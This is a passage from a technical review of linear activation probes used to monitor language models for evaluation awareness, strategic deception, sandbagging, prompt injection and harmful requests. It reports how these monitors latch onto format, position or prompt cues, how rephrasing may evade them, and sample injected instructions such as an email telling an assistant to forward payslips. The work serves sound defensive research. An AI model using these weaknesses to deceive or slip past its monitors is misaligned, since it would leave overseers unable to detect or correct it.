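Researchers often take each category from a different dataset, which lets a probe separate the categories by format alone. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 tasks, drawn equally from three benchmarks: one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the name of the benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels were the same.

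Sahoo and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the reply. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from task format.

Their evidence does not support this conclusion, because accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had been detecting a real difference in reasoning. Subtracting what the benchmark's name predicts moves the average activations of all three groups to almost the same point. The gap $w^{\top}\delta$ between any two of these averages is then close to zero for every direction $w$, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to detect.

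Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version without the benchmark's name to future work. In another test, they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, and the probe was still nearly perfect, which rules out the simplest explanation based on format. The probe might have relied on vocabulary, subject, style or the type of reasoning. The study shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, but it doesn't establish what the probe detected.

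Rewriting the prompts is a cleaner test than editing the activations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard training data consist of benchmark questions and messages from real users. Devbunova had another model rewrite the users' messages as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions. For tests in a conversational format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark. She trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

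| Prompts | Called a test by the standard probe | Called a test by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to detect the layout of benchmark questions. Devbunova had matched the two training groups for length, and rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so neither length nor tone explains the result.

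Nguyen and colleagues argued that their evaluation-awareness probe could not be relying on shortcuts, because it outperformed classifiers based on prompt length or the number of special characters. Devbunova's result shows this argument is too weak, since a probe can rely on prompt layout that neither measure captures. Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe on a different contrast, so it may not have this fault. Heidari and colleagues reduced the risk by building their probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic.

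The second probe's success is less certain than its score of 100% in the table suggests. Its evaluation examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The perfect score is also suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue has little to mark it as a test. Evaluating the probe on tests and user messages from new sources would help show whether it relies on recognising the sources.

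### Keep the situation, remove the act

A deception probe should not flag a reply in which the model had a reason to lie but told the truth. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. But they judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

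The 1% figure is weak evidence about honest replies in conversations where deception is at issue, because it comes from unrelated chat, which differs greatly from deceptive replies. One of the two training sets also makes errors on such honest replies likely. As in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the paired examples in that set differ only in the instruction to be honest or dishonest, so they never contrast a true reply with a false one.

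In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that this probe sometimes fires on completely honest replies, and that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive.

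Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much the instructions matter. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options compared, so the instruction pair might have accounted for less with more than three layers or a narrower choice of instructions.

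The best instruction pair differed between types of deception. On a test where models lie about well-known facts under pressure, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, so honest replies usually scored higher than lies. A pair about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one raised it to 0.697. Across ten tests, the standard pair averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair separately for each test gave an average of 0.797, but this choice used the test results.

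Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend building a probe for a specific type of deception. But on artificial data, such a probe was among the best three for its type in only 8 of 16 cases. They acknowledge that most of their results come from one layer of one model and their tests cover conversations rather than agents carrying out long tasks. Gemma 2 9B is also much smaller than the model behind the 2025 figures, which may explain some of the lower scores.

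They interpret the importance of instructions as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive. Jayabahu's work suggests a more cautious reading. In one experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no answer, so none of them could be a lie. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could still tell which instruction came before the reply. A probe that detects an instruction to deceive therefore does not necessarily detect lying.

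von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, kept the situation fixed on a larger scale. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half of them true and half written in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. The researchers then placed the true replies after the role-play prompts too. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

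| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (2025 probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honest and deceptive characters (2025 probe) | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The probe in the last row was trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, so it could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Anthropic's two-sentence recipe, which had worked well on the sleeper agents, reached only 0.549 with the original prompts and fell to 0.325.

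Some of the decline may come from the test itself. A model playing a flat-earther is unlikely to write that the Earth is round, so a true reply there is unusual text, and a probe may react to its unusualness. Von Klinski and colleagues consider this explanation. They also count role-played falsehoods as lies, whereas Natarajan and colleagues would like a monitor to ignore harmless role-play. The two studies can therefore score the same alarm differently, so a builder has to decide what the probe should flag before running this check.

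### Set the cue against the category

When a builder suspects that a probe relies on a particular cue, the most direct test is to run it on examples where the cue's usual relation to the category is reversed. A probe that relies entirely on the cue will rank these examples backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues did this with obedience. In ordinary data, a false reply often breaks the rule that an assistant should be honest, so a probe may learn to detect rule-breaking. They gave Llama 3.3 70B sums and told it to put each answer in square brackets. In the test data, correct answers always broke this instruction, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and wrong answers always followed it, as in "[11]".

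All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed in several other tests. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored lowest, though it had hardly changed in the role-play test. These results also fit the Boeing example, where the honest answer differed from what the prompt asked for.

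Two further tests reversed other cues. In one, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the other, the model played a character who privately held a false belief. Several earlier probes passed one or both tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The training data included both the true and the false answer to each question, so obedience was no longer correlated with truth. Their probe had a perfect AUROC on all three tests, which they say is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove these cues. The probe's AUROC of 0.976 with the same role-play prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters.

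A probe that passes the tests for every known cue may still rely on an unknown one. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which relies on a follow-up question, had nearly perfect scores on all three reversed cues, but its AUROC with the same role-play prompt was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more such cues exist and that their own probe may depend on some of them. They also studied only single exchanges, although models can drift into a role over a long conversation.

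### When a cue is good enough

Not every cue is arguably a shortcut. Requests for medical advice usually mention drugs or symptoms, so a probe that responds to those words is using real evidence. If a cue and the category always occurred together in the inputs the probe would receive, it would make no practical difference which one the probe detected.

A builder can measure how much a probe relies on a cue by testing it on cases where the cue is misleading. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, compares how often a classifier predicts a category when the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it with how often it does so when the cue is absent. For the medical probe, the builder could compare its predictions on harmless requests that mention a drug with its predictions on harmless requests that don't.

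Suppose that the probe flags 60% of the first group and 2% of the second. On a general chatbot where 2% of harmless requests mention a drug, the overall false-alarm rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 3\%$$

At a pharmacy where 70% of harmless requests mention a drug, the same calculation gives 43%. With the same probe, the cue might be good enough for the chatbot but is useless for the pharmacy.

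Even on the chatbot, some users would receive more false alarms than average. A pharmacist who mentions a drug in every message would have 60% of their harmless requests flagged. This is a serious problem if the alarm blocks the reply, but a minor one if it only adds a line advising the user to see a doctor.

A cue is also a poor basis for a monitor if someone has a reason to avoid it. People seeking medical advice have no reason to hide the names of their drugs, but someone seeking help with an attack can rephrase the request. The low detection rates on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that rephrasing may be enough to evade the probe, even for someone who knows nothing about it.

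The standard is stricter for an auditor. A probe that detects instructions to deceive could help a company find customers who give its chatbot such instructions. It is much less useful for finding a model that deceives without being told to, because there are no such instructions to detect. An auditor can also treat a flag as evidence that a model is lying only after the probe has been tested on honest replies in the same situation and has not flagged them.

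## Training with close negatives

When a probe relies on a misleading cue, its builder can add training examples that contain the cue but don't belong to the target category, as Devbunova did with users' messages rewritten as benchmark items. The closest such examples are *matched negatives*, each identical to a positive example except for the property the probe should detect. An October 2026 study of prompt-injection probes shows their benefits and drawbacks in detail.

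### Five versions of one email

In an indirect prompt injection, an AI agent reads an email or web page where a stranger has planted instructions, and follows them instead of its user's request. In one case, a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. A probe can screen everything the agent reads and pass suspicious items to a slower second check, such as another language model.

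In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied prompt-injection probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The models acted as agents in AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking service. The standard training data for these probes come from runs that contain an attack. The positives are moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in those runs. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read.

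Kale and Vishwanath compared five versions of the same moment to find out what such a probe detects. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to read an email from her son's school and put the class trip in her calendar.

| Test case | What the email contains besides the trip's date | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A block headed "Important message from Maria to her assistant", which tells it to forward her payslips to a stranger first | yes |
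| Plain-text attack | The same request to forward the payslips, without the block | yes |
| Clean twin | Nothing | no |
| Harmless look-alike | The same block, saying that the coach now leaves from the north gate | no |
| Harmless instruction | "Please pack a raincoat." | no |

Kale and Vishwanath count a text as an injection if it contains an instruction for the agent to do something the user did not request. The sentence about the raincoat is also an instruction, but it is meant for a human reader, so the probe should not flag it.

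### Passing the usual test without the model

Before examining the probes, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers not taken from the model's activations. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number and message count so far. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output (the text returned when the agent opens a file or an email) and all tool outputs together.

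In the standard test, these seven numbers gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, and the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86 in applications that also appeared in training. The lengths accounted for the rest, because an injection usually makes a tool output longer. The AUROC of the seven numbers fell to 0.65 to 0.75 against clean twins, which occur at the same point in the conversation, and to 0.59 to 0.65 against look-alikes, which are also of similar length.

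The standard probes detected part of the injection, since they ranked real attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87. But at the default probability threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. In Maria's case, the assistant would probably call for a second check on the school's email whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

### Retraining with matched negatives

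For every training attack that used the formatted block, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives, and the plain-text attack as a positive. They also added all moments from runs without any attack. There were about a tenth as many new negatives as old ones.

The table gives medians over the six models at the default threshold. For "seen" applications, the probe was trained on other tasks in the same four applications. For "new" applications, it was trained on two applications and tested on the other two.

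| Share flagged | Seen, standard probe | Seen, retrained | New, standard probe | New, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Some of the improvement came from a change of classifier. Kale and Vishwanath used a logistic regression that penalises large weights, and even on the old data it flagged only 59% of the clean twins in seen applications. But it still flagged 95% of the look-alikes, so the fall to 11% is due to the matched negatives.

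The result for harmless instructions is the most encouraging, because no probe had been trained on them. Adding the matched negatives to the training data reduced the share of these instructions that the same classifier flagged from 81% to 33%. The probe therefore learned something more general than how to recognise a particular kind of harmless block.

Some of the success in seen applications may be an artefact, because AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application and a probe could learn to recognise the account number. In new applications, which share none of these accounts, the median AUROC against clean twins rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.87 to 0.98 in seen applications. The standard test could not show these differences, since all the probes had an AUROC close to 1 on it.

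### Which negatives remove which shortcut

Kale and Vishwanath then added each ingredient separately, keeping the classifier and the layer fixed. These are the medians for seen applications:

| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| As many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
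| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins mostly remove the position shortcut. Attack-free moments from elsewhere in the conversation help much less, so the benefit comes mainly from harmless text at the points where attacks occur. Look-alikes remove the formatting shortcut.

It is less obvious why a probe trained with look-alikes as negatives still flags so many clean twins, since look-alikes also occur at the attack's position. A toy example suggests one possible reason. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, which respond to the position, the formatted block and the attacker's request. Ordinary moments lie at $(0,0,0)$, clean twins at $(4,0,0)$, look-alikes at $(4,3,0)$ and real attacks at $(4,3,1)$. Each row below gives weights that perfectly separate attacks from the training negatives, with the threshold halfway between the attacks and those negatives.

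| Negatives in training | Possible weights | Attack | Clean twin | Look-alike | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | $(4,3,1)$ | 26 | 16 | 25 | Both |
| Ordinary moments, clean twins | $(0,3,1)$ | 10 | 0 | 9 | Look-alike |
| Ordinary moments, look-alikes | $(3,-4,1)$ | 1 | 12 | 0 | Clean twin |
| All three | $(0,0,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A probe trained with look-alikes but no clean twins can weight the position towards an alarm and the formatting against one. The two cancel out in a look-alike, so training does not penalise this solution. However, a clean twin has the position without the formatting, so it sets off the alarm.

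The toy example also shows why training with close negatives can make a probe miss more attacks. A probe that uses every cue separates attacks from ordinary moments by 5.1 units along its direction, compared with 1 unit for a probe that uses only the request. If activations scatter equally in all directions, the request-only probe has a much smaller margin for error.

### What the retrained probe misses

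In new applications, the retrained probe flagged 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Look-alikes seem to be the main cause of the drop. Adding them alone cut the share flagged from 87% to 60%, while adding clean twins alone cut it to 76%.

Much of this loss comes from where the threshold lies. The retrained probe was better than the standard probe at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78), but its scores were lower overall. When the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins, the result for real attacks depended on the model. On Gemma-4-31B, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe caught 30%. On two Nvidia models, the retrained probe caught slightly fewer than the standard probe, and on Qwen3.5-9B both did badly.

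Stricter thresholds make matched negatives less important for detection. Kale and Vishwanath also tried a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, and counted only the attacks that had fooled the agent. In seen applications, the retrained probe caught 95% of these attacks, the same classifier trained on the old data caught 91%, and the standard probe caught 79%. In new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the retrained probe 74%. Each model had between 48 and 318 successful attacks, so small differences mean little.

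The clearest gain from retraining is fewer false alarms. At the default threshold in seen applications, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, while the retrained probe would send about 74,000. Even at the strict threshold from the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes, while the retrained probe flagged 2%.

The look-alikes in the training data all used the same formatted block. AgentDojo has other attack formats, including a simple "TODO:" and a heading that imitates a system message, and these appeared in the retrained probe's training data only in attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in those two formats, the retrained probe flagged 49% of them in applications seen in training and 21% in new ones. The same classifier trained without the look-alikes flagged 92% and 69%. The retrained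 probe still did much worse on these formats than on the block format.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar limit in prompt-injection detectors that read text instead of activations. They added harmless prompts with injection-like features to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on near misses they had curated themselves, but left many on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more of the same negatives did not help. They did not test whether negatives from the public collections would have closed the gap. When the same people write both the training negatives and the test, good test results may not carry over to real traffic, because the negatives and the test will probably resemble each other more than either resembles that traffic.

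### A text filter trained on the same data

If matched negatives fix a problem in the training data, they should also help a classifier that doesn't use activations. Kale and Vishwanath tested this with a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In seen applications, training on the new data cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%, and the share of clean twins it flagged from 51% to 8%.

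With the same data, this filter flagged fewer harmless examples of every kind than the probe did. At the threshold taken from the training applications, it also caught a median of 100% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, across the six models. The probe was better on plain-text attacks, catching 96% at the default threshold compared with the filter's 85%.

The probe had a larger advantage in new applications when both methods kept their thresholds from training. It caught 82% of successful attacks, and the filter caught 38%. But with thresholds set on the new application's traffic, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%. The case for activations here is therefore fairly narrow. Reading them takes almost no extra compute, they help with attacks that lack the usual formatting, and a threshold set on their scores transfers better to new applications.

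The text filter may do better on AgentDojo than it would on other attacks, since AgentDojo's attacks reuse a few fixed wordings that are easy to recognise by counting words. But the researchers did not compare their probe with larger text classifiers, which might do better than word counts. A builder should still train a simple text filter on the same examples as the probe, because without one it is impossible to tell how much the activations contribute.

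### Requiring evidence from more of the text

Close negatives may not be enough if the training method rewards a probe for reacting to single words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* about streaming probes, which score a conversation token by token while the model is still writing. They note that an earlier probe for biological-weapons requests kept raising false alarms on technical terms, although its training data included plenty of harmless text from the field.

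The labels in such data apply to whole exchanges, which average about 3,000 tokens, so the training method has to decide which tokens matter. Earlier methods give most of the weight to the highest-scoring passage. A pathogen's name can then dominate the result. He and colleagues average the token scores $z_t$ over windows of 16 tokens and train on the average of the eight highest windows:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad z_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar z_t$$

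A harmless exchange now counts as correctly classified only if its eight highest-scoring windows all score low. The researchers also penalise the probe when its window scores vary widely within a harmless training example, to discourage isolated spikes. In use, the probe smooths its scores over time instead of using only the top eight.

Averaging the top eight windows is a weaker requirement than it appears, because the windows overlap and one token can raise all eight. If one token scores 32 and all others score 0, the 16 windows containing that token each score 2. The average of the top eight is then also 2, the same as the highest window alone. The variance penalty and the smoothing therefore have to help limit the effect of a single token.

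The method nevertheless helped considerably. On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers measured AUROC over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, weighted towards the lowest rates. It rose from 65.4% for the earlier streaming probe to 78.8% with the new average, and to 82.2% when the penalty was added. The ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, which again shows that it is a poor measure of performance at low false-alarm rates.

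To test the effect of vocabulary directly, He and colleagues placed 64 alarming biological terms in harmless settings such as crossword clues, code comments and translations, which gave 448 prompts. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main test. The new probe beat the earlier streaming probe by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B. A fine-tuned language model also did worse on them, so the problem is not limited to probes. The test may have been too easy, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model rated clearly innocent.

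A single technical term in a harmless setting is an easy case for this approach. The probe still raised false alarms on long professional conversations, where technical terms appear throughout, and on players asking for strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. These conversations contain the sustained evidence that the method is meant to detect, so a builder would probably still need to include similar ones as close negatives to separate them from real requests.

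### Few positives and thousands of negatives

A probe builder may have too few positive examples to pair with negatives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positives, with either an equally small number of negatives or all those available. The full sets had 1,750 negatives for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers. For most probe types, they gave the two classes equal total weight in training so that the negatives didn't outweigh the few positives.

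Using all the negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. These averages cover only the five best types of probe, so a builder who cannot tell in advance which types are best may gain less. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain was close to zero.

The benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. When the researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages, the AUROC rose by 0.012, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 3.1 points. Doubling the number of spam examples with synthetic text from GPT-4o-mini also helped, about as much as adding the same amount of real spam, but increasing the number tenfold or more this way made the probes worse.

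These negatives were ordinary emails and honest answers, not near misses. In the toy example above, they would be further copies of $(0,0,0)$. They give a more accurate picture of normal text but don't stop the probe from using position or formatting. If positives are scarce, writing a few close negatives for each is therefore probably a better use of time than collecting another thousand ordinary ones, although Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this.

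### Asking the model before reading its activations

A builder can also ask the model to make the distinction and then train a probe on the activations that follow. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI call this prompted probing. They gave a version of GPT-4o a passage and a question about it, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the activations at the last token before the answer.

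Prompted probes did better than ordinary ones, especially with little training data or on kinds of text not seen in training. They need extra computation because the model must process the passage again with the question. Using the model's own answer was a reasonable alternative that needed no training examples, but probes could do substantially better with enough data.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity examined which part of the prompt helps. Their method, which takes less compute, appends an instruction of about 29 tokens to the user's message, reads the activations, and removes the instruction before the model replies. They tested probes on nine collections of malicious prompts, each time leaving the tested collection out of training. The table gives the average change in percentage points compared with no instruction.

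| Appended instruction | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Detection at 1% false alarms, Llama | AUROC, Gemma-4-12B | Detection at 1% false alarms, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the overall ranking even when the labels were meaningless. Naming the real classes improved detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, most of all on Llama, where the average detection rate rose from 31% to 51%. On Qwen3.5-9B all the changes were small, possibly because the ordinary probe was already good. The figures at 1% vary a lot between collections, and David and Fomin treat them as evidence of the effect's direction but not as a reliable measure of its size.

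Neither experiment tested matched near misses. David and Fomin compared malicious prompts with a shared pool of benign ones, including ordinary chat, and a probe can succeed at that without learning to separate similar prompts. For the medical probe, the natural experiment would be to ask whether the user wants advice about someone's health or help with a text about medicine. David and Fomin advise against making the instruction too specific, because instructions tailored to one benchmark did poorly on other kinds of input in a preliminary test.

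### Writing close negatives and holding some back

These results suggest a procedure, which the medical-advice probe can illustrate.

1. Write the boundary down as a rule before writing any examples. The rule might be that a message belongs to the category if the user wants guidance about a person's health. Two people who apply it separately to the same borderline messages will soon find out whether it is clear enough.

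2. List everything else that distinguishes the existing positives from the negatives, such as length, source, punctuation and position in the conversation. Then train a simple classifier on those features alone. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the test data cannot show that the probe has learned anything more.

3. Edit each positive in several ways. "Which painkiller is safe with my blood thinner?" becomes a close negative if the user asks for a translation of that sentence for a leaflet, because the drugs and the wording stay the same and only the request changes. A different negative can keep the grammar and replace the drugs with varnish and a table. The builder should also write positives without the usual form, such as "warfarin + ibuprofen ok??", so that the probe doesn't learn to ignore everything unusual. Every format that appears among the positives should also appear among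 the negatives, given the false alarms on harmless "TODO:" notices.

4. Keep all versions of one original on the same side of the split between training and test data. Kale and Vishwanath also divided their pool of harmless sentences in half, so that no sentence in a test look-alike had appeared in training.

5. Leave whole kinds of near miss out of training. The builder might train on translation and proofreading requests but keep hospital scenes from novels and questions about the history of medicine for the test. At least one of these kinds should come from real users or public collections, because Shire and Kim's detectors did so much better on curated near misses than on collected ones.

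6. Report the false-alarm rate for each kind separately, along with the detection rate on unusual positives, before and after adding the close negatives. If the probe fails on a kind that the builder held back, the examples can move into training, but a new kind then has to replace them in the test.

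## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

To predict how a probe will behave in use, a builder needs to know the false-alarm rate for each kind of near miss, how common each kind is in real traffic, and how rare the target is.

Suppose a probe screens a million inputs, of which 100 belong to the target category, and catches 95 of them. It also flags 30% of the inputs in a neighbouring category, which makes up 2% of the traffic, but only 0.1% of everything else.

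| Inputs | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Neighbouring category | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Everything else | 979,900 | 0.1% | 980 |

The probe raises 7,075 alarms, and just over 1% of them are real. The neighbour causes about 6,000 of the 6,980 false ones.

By the usual measures, this is an excellent probe. It detects 95% of targets and flags only 0.7% of other inputs. Its AUROC must be at least 0.94, because a random target scores above the threshold with probability 0.95, a random non-target scores below it with probability 0.993, and whenever both happen the pair is in the right order. The alarms are mostly false because the targets are so rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are targets, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

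$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With one target in 10,000 inputs and a detection rate of 95%, half of the alarms are real only if $f$ is below 0.01%.

Based on the table, halving the false-alarm rate on the neighbour would remove 3,000 false alarms per million inputs, while halving the rate on everything else would remove 490. A builder who never tested the neighbour would expect about 1,000 false alarms but get about 7,000.

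### Benchmarks full of distant negatives

Published false-alarm rates can come almost entirely from inputs like those in the last row. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a monitor for harmful prompts that projects the last token's activation at each layer onto a separate direction for that layer, then classifies the shape of the resulting sequence. They tested it on seven harmless benchmarks with four models. With every model, it flagged none of the school maths problems in GSM8K and none of the coding prompts, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

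Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the false-alarm rate was 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the model. The perfect results on code and maths, which Mohammad and Bayazıt call particularly notable, provide almost no evidence about harder cases, because a maths problem looks so little like a harmful request. They also lower the average. With Llama-3.1-8B, the monitor flagged 5.3% of Alpaca but averaged 1.2% across all seven benchmarks. Adding ten more maths benchmarks with no false alarms would lower that average to 0.5% without changing the monitor.

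Mohammad and Bayazıt also used XSTest, which, unlike Alpaca, deliberately includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They reported scores of 90.8 to 95.8 on F1, a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms in one number. On a balanced test set, a score of 94 could come from either of two monitors that would be very different for users: one that flags 12% of the harmless prompts and misses no harmful ones, or one that flags no harmless prompts and misses 12% of the harmful ones.

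### A good ranking with no usable threshold

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested what happens when the threshold must be fixed in advance. The main experiment used AgentDojo, the simulated workplace from the prompt-injection study. After an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B read a text containing a planted instruction, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times because the agent's choices are partly random.

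One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. Gao then set thresholds on 100 calibration cases in which the agent had behaved safely at least once, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% or 10% of such cases. In the table, a false alarm means the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt in a case, and a catch means it flagged at least one unsafe attempt.

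| Monitor | Caught, 5% threshold | Caught, 10% threshold | False alarms, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |
| Last-token activation | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Text only | 2 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Last-token activation and text | 1 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |

The monitor with the AUROC of 0.922 caught no attacks at the 5% threshold. A few outliers can cause this. The 5% rule set the threshold at the second-highest score among the 100 calibration cases, so if two harmless cases outscore every attack, no attack reaches the threshold. Two outliers in a hundred lower the AUROC by only about 0.02.

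The other three monitors failed in a different way. At the threshold meant to give a 10% false alarm rate, they raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases. The last-token monitor raised 14 in 75 cases. Gao calculates that there would be only a 0.2% chance of 14 or more if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The two sets came from the same benchmark and differed only in the users' tasks, so a company that sets a threshold on its test data and then applies it to real customers will probably see a larger shift.

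Gao's plan required at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, and this test had fewer, so the paper labels it as having too little support. The test also covers only one type of attack and one layer of a small model. The result is a reason to distrust AUROC as a measure of readiness, but it is weak evidence about how often activation monitors fail.

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean a better alarm. On another dataset, where the monitor predicts whether a model will refuse a request, Gao retrained it to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a version aimed at 5% made detection much worse. A builder choosing between two probes should still compare their detection rates at the false-alarm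 rate they intend to use.

### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

Gao counts false alarms per case because that is how people experience them. Someone whose assistant stops halfway through a task has been interrupted, whether one step in the task set off the alarm or five did. If a probe has a false-alarm rate of $p$ at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

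$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| $p$ = 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the builder would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If one odd phrase stays in the conversation and sets off the probe at every step, the risk for the whole task is still 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, ten steps at 5% add up to 50%. The builder can't tell which case is closer by testing individual messages, so they have to score whole conversations or tasks and count how many contain an alarm.

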